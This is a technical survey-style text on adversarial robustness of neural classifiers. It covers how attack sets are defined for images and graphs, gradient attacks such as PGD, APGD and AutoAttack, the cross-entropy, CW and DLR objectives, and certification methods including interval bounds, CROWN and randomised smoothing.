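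Each attack returns a single perturbation $\delta_w^{\text{adv}}(x)$, so the attack set is $A_w(x)=\{x+\delta_w^{\text{adv}}(x)\}$ and the robust margin is the margin at that one point. Farnia and colleagues prove a separate bound for each attack, assuming that the loss is never too flat.

The settings of the attack become part of what each theorem covers. The PGM bound contains $r$ and $\alpha$, so a guarantee for ten steps is not a guarantee for twenty. WRM is further still from a fixed set, because the weights determine the size of the perturbation as well as its direction. At a smooth maximum of the WRM objective, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the penalty:

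$$\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)=\lambda\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\delta\|=\frac{\|\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)\|}{\lambda}$$

A model with a steeper loss therefore faces larger perturbations at the same $\lambda$. The FGM and PGM bounds contain $B+\varepsilon$, whereas the WRM bound contains $B+\frac1\lambda\prod_i\|W_i\|_2$, so doubling one layer's weights doubles its perturbation term. Two networks with the same WRM loss at the same $\lambda$ may have faced perturbations of quite different sizes.

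Xiao and colleagues write $R_\gamma$ for the loss over the whole ball and $R_\gamma^{\text{adv}}$ for the loss against a named attack. They prove their bounds for $R_\gamma$, arguing that attacks keep improving and a guarantee against one of them is limited. If the attack always stays inside the ball, $R_\gamma^{\text{adv}}$ is at most $R_\gamma$, since the ball contains everything the attack could return. But the difference between test and training loss can be larger or smaller under a named attack than over the whole ball, depending on whether the attack misses more errors on training examples or on new ones.

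Dependence on the weights is not a problem if the search is exact. An algorithm that always returned an input with the smallest margin in the ball would return different inputs for different weights, but the margin at the returned input would always equal the minimum over the fixed ball. Xiao and colleagues use this equivalence when they write $R_\gamma$ both as the probability that some point in the ball has a margin of at most $\gamma$ and using the perturbation that maximises the loss $\ell$. The two expressions agree if the input with the largest loss is also the one with the smallest margin, which cross-entropy does not guarantee with three or more classes.

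The field's terminology does not always make the distinction clear. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, says that the robust margin loss requires the model to classify the entire norm ball correctly. It then presents Farnia and colleagues' theorem as a "robust generalization bound", although the theorem covers only the single point FGM returns.

The same algorithm can also produce a fixed set. Suppose a researcher runs PGM once against a reference network, saves the altered images, and tests other networks on them. The saved images are a finite list that does not change with the other networks' weights, so mathematically they behave as a fixed set. They may be a poor test, because an image that fools the reference network need not fool a different one. A set is algorithmic when someone recomputes it for each new set of weights.

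### A one-dimensional example

A single input value is enough to show what recomputing the set can do. Let the clean input be $x=0$ and the budget $\varepsilon=1$, so the adversary may choose any $x'$ between −1 and 1. Let the margin be

$$M(x')=1+w\,x'-4\max(0,\,x'-0.5)$$

where $w$ is a weight close to zero. A small ReLU network with constant terms can produce this margin. It is almost flat from −1 to 0.5 and then falls steeply, reaching $w-1$ at $x'=1$.

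A one-step sign attack, the one-dimensional version of FGM, uses the slope of the margin at $x=0$, which is $w$. To reduce the margin, the attack moves $x$ by the full budget, to the left if $w$ is positive and to the right if $w$ is negative.

| | $w=0.01$ | $w=-0.01$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean margin at $x=0$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input the attack returns | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Margin at that input | 0.99 | −1.01 | −2.00 |
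| Smallest margin on the interval | −0.99 | −1.01 | −0.02 |

The smallest margin is at $x'=1$ for both weights, and its value hardly changes. The attack finds it for $w=-0.01$, but for $w=0.01$ it goes to the other end of the interval, where the model is correct with a margin of 0.99. At a threshold of zero, this example is an error for both weights under the fixed interval. Under the algorithmic set, it is an error for $w=-0.01$ but correct for $w=0.01$, although the weights differ by only 0.02.

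Such a jump cannot happen with a fixed set. Changing $w$ by 0.02 changes the margin at any given $x'$ in the interval by $0.02\,|x'|$, which is at most 0.02, so the smallest margin also changes by at most 0.02. Xiao and colleagues base their bounds on this property. It holds for any fixed set, whatever its shape, but fails for $A_w(x)$ because the points in that set change with the weights.

More steps don't help here. The slope is 0.01 everywhere to the left of 0.5, so a PGM attack that starts at zero with steps of 0.25 moves left to −1 and stays there. Starting from several random points would find the drop on the right, but how well an attack searches is separate from whether its set changes with the weights.

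The jump can happen even when the algorithm solves its problem exactly. Suppose WRM has $\lambda=4$ and the loss is minus the margin. For $w=0.01$, the best perturbation is $\delta=-0.0025$, which leaves the margin at almost exactly 1. For $w=-0.01$, the best perturbation is $\delta=1.0025$, and the margin is about −1.02. The penalised objective has two peaks of nearly equal height, and the small change in $w$ reverses which one is higher. The second perturbation also lies just outside the interval from −1 to 1, which WRM allows. Farnia and colleagues' WRM theorem excludes this function because it requires the gradient of the loss to change at a rate below $\lambda$, and here the gradient jumps at $x'=0.5$.

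### Attack sets for graphs

In graph classification, each input is a whole graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A feature matrix $X$ has one row of numbers for each node, and an adjacency matrix $A$ records which pairs of nodes share an edge. The adversary can change either matrix, so the attack set needs a limit on changes to each.

Sun and Lin define the attack set $\delta_w(G)$ algorithmically, for a graph $G$ and weights $w$. Their theorems, however, are about what they call an $\varepsilon$-attack, in which an altered graph $G'=(X',A')$ must satisfy $\|X'-X\|_2\le\varepsilon$ and $A'$ can be any adjacency matrix. These limits do not depend on the weights.

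The theorems are supported only if the $\varepsilon$-attack is the set of all graphs within the limits, though it could also be read as any algorithm whose outputs stay within them. To compare two weight vectors, the proof takes the worst graph for one and evaluates the other network on it, which is valid only if both adversaries choose from the same set. An algorithm that obeyed the limits but returned different graphs for the two networks could produce a jump like the one in the example above. Liang and colleagues keep the notation $\delta_w(G)$, and their definition is ambiguous in the same way, since it requires every graph in the set to obey the limits but does not require the set to contain all the graphs that do.

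#### Measuring the feature change

The two papers also measure the feature change differently. Sun and Lin use the spectral norm of the whole matrix $X'-X$, while Liang and colleagues use its largest row norm, written $\|X'-X\|_{2,\infty}$, which is the greatest distance that any single node's features move. For a graph with $n$ nodes,

$$\|X'-X\|_{2,\infty}\;\le\;\|X'-X\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt n\,\|X'-X\|_{2,\infty}$$

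At the same $\varepsilon$, the row-norm set contains the spectral-norm set and can be much larger. Suppose a graph has 100 nodes and the adversary shifts the features of every node by the same vector of length $\varepsilon$. The largest row norm of this change is $\varepsilon$, so Liang and colleagues' definition allows it. Its spectral norm is $10\varepsilon$, so Sun and Lin's definition would allow such a shift only up to length $\varepsilon/10$.

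The choice of norm matters because both kinds of network average over the nodes in their last step. Under the row norm, the adversary can move the graph's average feature vector by up to $\varepsilon$, whatever the number of nodes $n$. Under the spectral norm, the limit is $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, so the same budget lets the adversary move the average less in larger graphs. Sun and Lin's introduction describes $\varepsilon$ as the attack level on a graph node, which suggests the row norm, but their formal definition limits the matrix as a whole.

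The papers also measure the clean features differently. If all 100 nodes have the same feature vector of length 1, the bound $B$ on the clean input must be at least 10 under the spectral norm but can be 1 under the row norm. Both papers' generalisation bounds contain the factor $B+\varepsilon$, but the papers define both $B$ and $\varepsilon$ differently.

#### Unrestricted wiring

An adversary who can choose any adjacency matrix has a very large attack set. A graph with 10 nodes has 45 pairs of nodes, so the set contains $2^{45}$ graphs, or about 35 trillion. If the adversary could add or remove at most three edges, the set would contain 15,226.

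The larger set also changes which problems a classifier can solve. Butane and isobutane both have four carbon atoms and ten hydrogen atoms, and differ only in their bonds. Suppose the features record only the element of each atom, and the label says whether the carbon chain is branched. If we list the atoms of both molecules in the same order, their feature matrices are identical. An adversary who can rewire the edges freely can turn either molecule into the other, so the two have the same attack set. A classifier with a positive robust margin on both would have to assign two different labels to every graph in that set, so every classifier makes a robust error on at least one of the molecules. In general, a low robust loss over this set is possible only if the node features nearly determine the label by themselves, but most people use graph networks because the edges carry information.

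None of this has much effect on the generalisation bounds. A graph convolutional network, one of the two types that Sun and Lin study, mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours through multiplication by a matrix $P_G$. The entries of $P_G$ come from the adjacency matrix, scaled by the number of neighbours, and this scaling keeps its spectral norm at or below 1 however the nodes are connected. Rewiring the graph therefore cannot raise the upper limit on how much the network amplifies its input. Sun and Lin conclude that edge attacks have no significant effect on the bound, so one could leave them out of the generalisation analysis and concentrate on the optimisation error they cause.

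That advice concerns only the gap. In the butane example, the robust loss would be high on both training and new molecules, so the gap could be close to zero for a classifier that is useless under attack. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their bound, which relies on the same ceiling of 1 and so does not distinguish one pattern of edge changes from another. The complexity term is the same for an adversary who may flip three edges as for one who may rewire the whole graph. They suggest analysing the difference between the original and the altered $P_G$ instead.

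Without the scaling, rewiring does affect the bound. Sun and Lin's result for message passing networks, a broader family, also allows $P_G$ to be the plain adjacency matrix, whose spectral norm is at most the largest number of neighbours of any node. For butane the norm is therefore at most 4, but it rises to 13 if the adversary connects all 14 atoms to one another. The constant in their theorem is the largest norm over the data distribution, so for the bound to cover an unrestricted edge attack, that maximum has to include the rewired graphs as well as the clean ones.

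#### Changes that alter the true class

Unrestricted wiring is an extreme case of a common problem with graph attack sets. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) notes that most work on node classification, the task of labelling individual nodes, assumes every graph in the perturbation set preserves the node's true class. People can check this for an image by looking at it, but they can't easily inspect a rewired graph, and the sets in use often allow large changes to a node's neighbourhood.

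The paper uses a reference classifier $g$ to stand in for the true class. If a perturbation changes the class that $g$ assigns to a node but the model under test keeps its old prediction, the paper calls the model over-robust at that node. This behaviour improves the ordinary robust margin, because the label is held fixed across the entire set. To correct this, the paper proposes cutting off the perturbation set at the decision boundary of $g$. The resulting set depends on $g$ but not on the model under test, so it is still fixed in the sense used here. The set's quality depends on how closely $g$ tracks the true class.

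### What a reported robust loss must state

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as part of the specification of robustness. For a ball around an image, the norm, radius and pixel scale describe the set completely. A finite list needs its members or the rule that generates them, and a union needs the norm and budget of each part. A graph attack needs the matrix norm for the feature change and a separate rule for the edges, because "$\varepsilon=0.1$" alone could mean either of the feature sets above and doesn't specify which edges may change.

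A report must also specify whether the attack set is fixed or generated by an algorithm. An error of 45% over all $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of at most 8/255 covers every point in the ball, so establishing it takes an exact search or a proof. An error of 45% under 20 steps of PGM, each of size 2/255, within that ball covers only one point per image, so the error over the whole ball may be higher. To reproduce the second figure, a reader needs to know the loss that the attack maximises, its starting points, the number of restarts, and whether it used the gradients of the model under test or another model's.

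All of this applies to both terms of a generalisation gap. Developers often record training error under a quick attack while the weights are still changing, but measure test error under a slower, stronger attack on the final weights. The difference between the two errors then combines the effects of new data and a different attack set.

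## Finding the smallest margin: attacks, surrogate objectives and certificates

Finding the exact smallest margin in a norm ball is computationally infeasible for most deep networks, so researchers bound it from above and below. An attack searches the ball for an altered input with a small margin, and the margin it finds is an upper bound on the robust margin. A certificate proves that no input in the ball has a margin below some value, which gives a lower bound. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the same two approaches and note that proofs are much harder to obtain in practice.

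### Why the search is hard

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive. Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear, and finding the smallest lead over a given rival is a convex problem that standard software can solve. But a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ patterns of active units, and for 100 units this bound is more than $10^{30}$. Many of these patterns never occur inside a small ball, but for a network of realistic size too many remain to check one by one.

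The alternative is to start somewhere in the ball and keep moving in whichever direction lowers the margin. This can end at a local minimum, where no small move lowers the margin further, although a lower margin exists elsewhere in the ball.

To see how serious this problem is, Mądry and colleagues ran such a search, with cross-entropy as the objective, from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, so the searches had found many different local maxima of the loss. But the loss values at those points were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

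### Projected gradient descent

The search they used was projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack in the literature. The PGM attack of Farnia and colleagues is a version of it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget it works as follows:

1. **Start.** Choose a random point in the ball, or the clean input itself.
2. **Gradient.** With the weights fixed, compute how the objective changes with each input value. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
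3. **Step.** Move every input value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that improves the objective.
4. **Projection.** Move any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.
5. **Repeat.** Go back to step 2 a set number of times, and keep the best point found along the way.
6. **Restart.** Run the whole procedure again from a new random point, and keep the best result of all the runs.

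If the objective is the margin, steps 3 and 4 together are

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x M\big(f_w(x^{(t)}),y\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. When the attacker maximises a loss instead, the minus sign becomes a plus. The projection also has to respect the range of valid pixel values. For example, a colour value of 3 with a budget of 8 levels could go from −5 to 11, but image files don't allow negative values, so the permitted range is 0 to 11. If the attack has reached 10 and the next step would add 2, the projection returns 11. Carlini and Wagner also round the result to whole levels, because an attack that works only with fractional values is not an attack on an image file.

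An attack that doesn't keep the best point it finds can raise a network's accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images from the one-step sign attack. At the end of training, it classified 75.43% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 94.22% of those altered by the same attack. Under a stronger attack, its accuracy was 0.00%. If the one-step attack had compared each altered image with the clean one and kept the worse of the two, it could not have raised the accuracy above 75.43%. Mądry and colleagues saw similar behaviour and explained it as overfitting to the narrow set of images that a one-step attack produces.

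More steps and restarts make an attack stronger, up to a point. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, an attack with 40 steps from one start left an accuracy of 93.2%. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Restarts help because only some starting points lead to an error. If one start in fifty succeeds on an image, a single run finds the error 2% of the time and 20 runs find it about 33% of the time.

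#### What an attack proves

Every point $\hat x$ that an attack returns lies in the attack set, so its margin is at least the smallest margin in the set:

$$M(f_w(\hat x),y)\ \ge\ RM(f_w(x),y)$$

An error that the attack finds is therefore real. If the attack finds none, the example may be safe or the attack may have missed an error. So the error rate under attack is a lower bound on the robust error and, equivalently, the accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the robust accuracy. More generally, for any threshold $\gamma$, the fraction of examples on which the attack reaches a margin of at most $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the fraction whose robust margin is at most $\gamma$.

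#### The choice of step size

Attacks often miss errors because of their step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops improving, whatever the size, so running many steps does not by itself make an attack strong. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ to move quickly around the ball, and checks its progress at set points, starting 22% of the way through the run. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last check and the best value has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

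On 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD when both maximised cross-entropy. Switching APGD's objective to the margin reduced the average to 49.46%. Changing the objective therefore lowered accuracy by over five times as much as changing the step rule.

### Why maximising cross-entropy can miss an error

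Cross-entropy depends on how far each rival is behind the true class or ahead of it. Writing $d_j$ for the score of rival $j$ minus the score of the true class, we get

$$\ell = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{d_j}\Big), \qquad M=-\max_{j\ne y} d_j$$

Suppose there are three classes and the attack has found two candidates:

| | Rival minus true class | Margin | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
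| Candidate A | (0.1, −10) | −0.1 | 0.744 | wrong |
| Candidate B | (−0.05, −0.05) | 0.05 | 1.066 | correct |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy returns B, so the example is counted as robust even though A is misclassified. B has the higher loss because both rival classes score close to the true class and both add to the sum. In A, one rival scores higher than the true class, but the other adds almost nothing.

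If the classifier is wrong or tied at an input, at least one $d_j$ is zero or more, so the loss is at least $\log(1+1)=\log2\approx0.693$. A maximum loss below $\log 2$ over the whole attack set therefore proves that the example is robust. If the classifier is right at an input, every $d_j$ is negative and the loss is below $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, so a loss of $\log K$ or more proves an error. With ten classes, any loss between 0.693 and 2.303 is compatible with both outcomes.

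Proving robustness requires the true maximum or a proven upper bound on it. If the highest value an attack finds is 0.5, the maximum is at least 0.5 but could be higher.

We can also bound how much the cross-entropy objective loses. At any input, the sum of the $e^{d_j}$ is at least $e^{-M}$, its largest term, and at most $(K-1)e^{-M}$. Let $\hat x$ be the exact maximiser of cross-entropy. Its loss is at least the loss at the input with the smallest margin, so

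$$e^{-RM}\le (K-1)\,e^{-M(f_w(\hat x),y)}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad M(f_w(\hat x),y)-RM\le\log(K-1)$$

The margin at the point of largest loss exceeds the smallest margin by at most 0.69 score units with three classes, 2.20 with ten and 6.91 with a thousand. With two classes the margins are equal, because cross-entropy then depends on the margin alone. In equation 4 of their paper, Xiao and colleagues treat the largest loss and the smallest margin as occurring at the same input for any number of classes. If the attack set contained only A and B, the example would count as an error by its smallest margin but as correct by the margin at the point of largest loss.

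#### A linear example

The problem remains even when an attack finds the global maximum of cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the point in the ball with the highest cross-entropy is correctly classified, while another point in the ball is misclassified. The scores for an input $(x_1,x_2)$ are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The clean input is $(0,-1)$, the true class is the first, and the $\ell_2$ budget is 0.8.

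The clean scores are 1, 0 and 0. Cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the prediction is still correct. Moving the clean input by $(0.566,\,0.566)$ gives scores of 0.434, −0.566 and 0.566, so the third class's score exceeds the first's by 0.131. The closed form for linear classifiers gives the same robust margin, $1-0.8\sqrt2\approx-0.131$. But the cross-entropy there is only 0.920, compared with 0.970 at $(0,-0.2)$.

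Doubling all the weights changes no predictions, but it moves the maximum of cross-entropy to a perturbation of about $(0.475,\,0.644)$ or its mirror image, both of which cause errors. Larger scores make the highest-scoring wrong class dominate the sum, so cross-entropy behaves more like the margin. Multiplying every score by $c$ reduces the largest possible gap between the margin at the cross-entropy maximum and the smallest margin to $\log(K-1)/c$, measured in the original score units.

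#### Vanishing gradients

Large scores can also push the probability of the true class very close to 1, where the gradient of cross-entropy is almost zero. Rounding can then make the gradient exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from the clean value of 81.30% to 79.67%, while other attacks reduced it to about 40%. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss made ordinary PGD far more effective.

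Dividing the scores restores the gradient but increases the possible miss in the original units, so no single scale is best for every network.

### Objectives based on the margin

The direct solution is to minimise the margin itself. In the literature on attacks, minus the margin is known as the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{j\neq y}f_w(x)[j]-f_w(x)[y]=-M(f_w(x),y)$$

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin objective by experiment. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen target class. To do this, it minimises a weighted sum of the distance and an objective that measures how far the network is from choosing that class. They compared seven objectives on 1,000 random MNIST cases. With randomly chosen target classes and their preferred method of keeping pixels in range, the margin objective and cross-entropy both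 succeeded every time, but the average $\ell_2$ change was 3.47 for the margin objective and 4.35 for cross-entropy.

They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, although three of the others failed in at least a quarter of these cases. They again attribute the poor performance to the gradient, which for cross-entropy was typically around $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and ½ near the adversarial one, so no single weight could balance loss against distance across that range.

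Weak attacks can miss a large amount of error. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images.

#### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Like the margin, the CW loss changes when we rescale the scores, so Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could still disable the attack. They proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Logits are another name for scores. With $s_1\ge s_2\ge s_3$ as the three highest scores,

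$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{M(f_w(x),y)}{s_1-s_3}$$

For the cat photograph with scores 4.1, 3.3 and −0.6, the DLR loss is −0.8/4.7, or about −0.17, and multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change it. Across the $\ell_\infty$ networks in the comparison, accuracy under attacks using the CW loss was up to 21 percentage points higher than under attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

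The DLR loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong, so its sign is enough to count errors at $\gamma=0$. It is less suitable for a robust loss with a positive threshold. Suppose the first class is correct and an attack compares two candidates, one with scores of 10, 9.5 and 0 and the other with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The margins are 0.5 and 0.2, but the DLR losses are −0.05 and −0.5, so an attack that maximises DLR returns the first candidate. At $\gamma=0.3$ it would miss an error, because only the second candidate's margin is below the threshold.

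#### Targeting each rival in turn

Even the margin is hard to minimise, because the strongest rival can change as the input moves. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one input value and three classes. Within the budget, the first rival approaches the true class but never overtakes it as the input moves right, while the second rival does overtake it as the input moves left. PGD on the margin moves in whichever direction reduces the margin from its random start, so it has a 50% chance of finding the error with one start and 75% with two.

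Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack uses each restart to minimise the lead over a different rival, so it finds the error every time with two restarts. It applies the exchange of minimisations from the definition of the robust margin. For a linear classifier, each lead is a linear function, which has no false minima on a convex set, whereas the smallest of several linear functions can have many. Gowal and colleagues use this to prove that the attack is exact for linear classifiers if it gets at least $K-1$ restarts. In a million random three-class problems, ordinary PGD with two restarts found 96.16% of the possible errors and MultiTargeted found all of them.

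The proof does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues say that networks can be constructed on which ordinary PGD does better. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 88.36%, but carefully tuned ordinary PGD reduced it to 88.21%.

#### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, now a standard test for claims of robustness. It has fixed settings, so that researchers testing their own defences cannot choose weak ones:

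- APGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps and one start.
- APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed at nine rival classes in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the nearest error instead of the worst point within a budget, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs only the network's scores, so vanishing gradients do not affect it.

An example counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table gives the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Mądry and colleagues' network, Atzmon and colleagues' network, a defence by Chang Xiao and colleagues (2020, not the group that proved the PAC-Bayesian bounds), and one of two models by Pang and colleagues (2020). The budget is 8/255 for the Mądry and Pang models and 0.031 for the other two.

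| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Chang Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient attacks held up fairly well for their network. They had measured an accuracy of 45.8% with 20 steps of PGD, and better attacks over the following years lowered that by less than two points. The other rows show that this does not hold for every network. FAB found no errors on the network by Chang Xiao and colleagues, and attacking the cross-entropy loss found almost none on the one by Pang and colleagues. In Croce and Hein's evaluation of 49 models, AutoAttack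 gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

The margin has its minimum in the right place, but an attack can find that minimum more easily if it follows a different loss for part of the search. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some networks. Switching between cross-entropy and another loss within one run was always stronger than using either alone, with average improvements of 1.05 points for CW and 1.39 for DLR.

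### Adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game

Robey and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. In the usual formulation, the attacker maximises cross-entropy and the defender minimises it. Replacing the error count with a smooth upper bound is sound for the defender, because pushing down an upper bound also pushes down the error. For the attacker it is unsound, because raising an upper bound need not raise the error. They therefore give the two players different objectives:

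$$\min_w\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i^*),y_i\big), \qquad \delta_i^*\in\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}M\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

The attacker finds the point where the margin is smallest, and the defender still minimises cross-entropy there. The game is no longer zero-sum because the two players optimise different quantities.

The BETA attack (for "best targeted attack") keeps a separate perturbation for each of the $K-1$ rival classes. At every step, a standard optimiser moves each perturbation to raise its rival's score relative to the true class, and a projection returns it to the ball and the valid pixel range. At the end, BETA selects the perturbation with the smallest margin. Training then updates the weights on that one perturbed image. With ten classes, each attack step has to update nine perturbations.

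#### Results as an attack

Robey and colleagues tested BETA, with 30 steps and one start, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on a public leaderboard. The networks' accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, but BETA ran about five times faster. Targeted APGD with the same number of steps was at least as strong as BETA on all nine networks. Both methods attack each rival class separately, and the results support that approach more than they support BETA's objective or optimiser.

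#### Results as a training method

The training experiments used a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Under ordinary adversarial training, robust test accuracy peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell, a pattern known as robust overfitting. Against 40 steps of PGD, accuracy fell from 45.91% at the best checkpoint to 39.45% at the last. When BETA replaced PGD during training, it fell from 45.22% to 45.00%.

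The difference between the training methods was smaller under APGD. From the best checkpoint to the last, accuracy fell from 44.36% to 42.62% with ordinary training and from 44.32% to 44.12% with BETA training, so the two methods were almost equal at the best checkpoint. On the last checkpoint of ordinary training, APGD, supposedly the stronger attack, missed errors that plain PGD had found on at least 3% of the test images. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong objective for the attacker. One architecture on one dataset is limited evidence for that, and BETA training also uses more computation on each image.

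They also claim that the usual formulation voids all guarantees about robustness, which goes too far. At any error the cross-entropy is at least $\log2$, so the share of training examples with a robust margin of at most zero satisfies

$$\hat R_0\ \le\ \frac{1}{m\log2}\sum_{i=1}^m\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i^*),y_i\big)\ \le\ \frac{1}{m\log2}\sum_{i=1}^m\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

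The right-hand side is the usual objective divided by $\log 2$. If it is small, the robust training error is small too, even if the attacker's chosen points are correctly classified. Robey and colleagues' objective gives the tighter bound. Both bounds require an exact solution to the inner problem, which neither PGD nor BETA is guaranteed to find for a deep network.

### Certificates

A certificate replaces the search with a proof that the robust margin is at least some number $c(x)$, so that $c(x)\le RM(f_w(x),y)$. The example is safe whenever $c(x)$ is positive. If $c(x)$ is negative, the example may still be safe, because the bound may be too loose.

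#### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation follows a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Suppose the input $x'$ can be anything from −1 to 1 and the margin is

$$M(x')=0.75+\max(0,x')-2\max(0,x'-0.5)$$

The first ReLU unit outputs between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. Combining the lowest value of the first with the highest of the second gives a lower bound on the margin of $0.75+0-1=-0.25$, so interval bounds cannot certify the example, even though the true smallest margin is 0.75. The bound is too low because the first unit outputs 0 only when $x'\le0$ and the second outputs 0.5 only when $x'=1$, which cannot both hold for the same input.

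#### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on the input by enclosing each one between straight lines. On this interval, $\max(0,x')$ is never below $x'/2$, and $\max(0,x'-0.5)$ is never above $(x'+1)/4$. Substituting these gives

$$M(x')\ \ge\ 0.75+\frac{x'}2-\frac{x'+1}{2}=0.25$$

The terms in $x'$ cancel, and the example is certified. CROWN, a widely used verification method, works with linear bounds of this type.

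A complete verifier splits the problem into cases. If $x'\le0.5$, the second unit is off and the margin is at least 0.75. If $x'>0.5$, both units are on and the margin is $1.75-x'$, which is also at least 0.75. This gives the exact answer, but each unit whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases. Verifiers save some work by discarding any case in which a quickly computed lower bound on the margin is already positive.

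#### Lipschitz bounds

The Lipschitz certificate, the clean margin minus $L\varepsilon$, needs only one constant for the whole ball. Here the slope is never steeper than 1, so the certificate is $0.75-1=-0.25$, the same as interval bounds give. It is more useful when $L$ is small, so some researchers design networks to keep $L$ small. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), such methods are clearly the best for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$.

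All these bounds tend to be very loose on networks trained without them, so researchers usually train the network to make its certificate tight. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares several such training methods using CROWN. It also reports accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound on the accuracy a complete verifier could certify.

#### Randomised smoothing

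Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier from the one we started with. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and predicts the most common class. If the true class has a probability of at least $p>\frac12$ under this noise, no $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is about 0.64. Since we can only estimate $p$ from samples, the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

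The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for large models. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists a combination of smoothing and adversarial training that certifies 45.0% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0 and 28.0% at 2.0. More noise allows larger radii but makes classification harder. For the method in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 left certified accuracy at radius 0.75 unchanged at 44.3% but increased it at radius 2.0 from 8.52% to 12.5%.

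An attack on the original network gives an upper bound on its robust margin, but a certificate for the smoothed network does not give a lower bound on that margin.

#### Attacked and certified accuracy together

When the classifier, the attack set and the test examples are the same, the two kinds of evidence bracket the true value:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

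*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of validation examples for which a verifier proves robustness over the whole ball, and reports it next to accuracy under AutoAttack.

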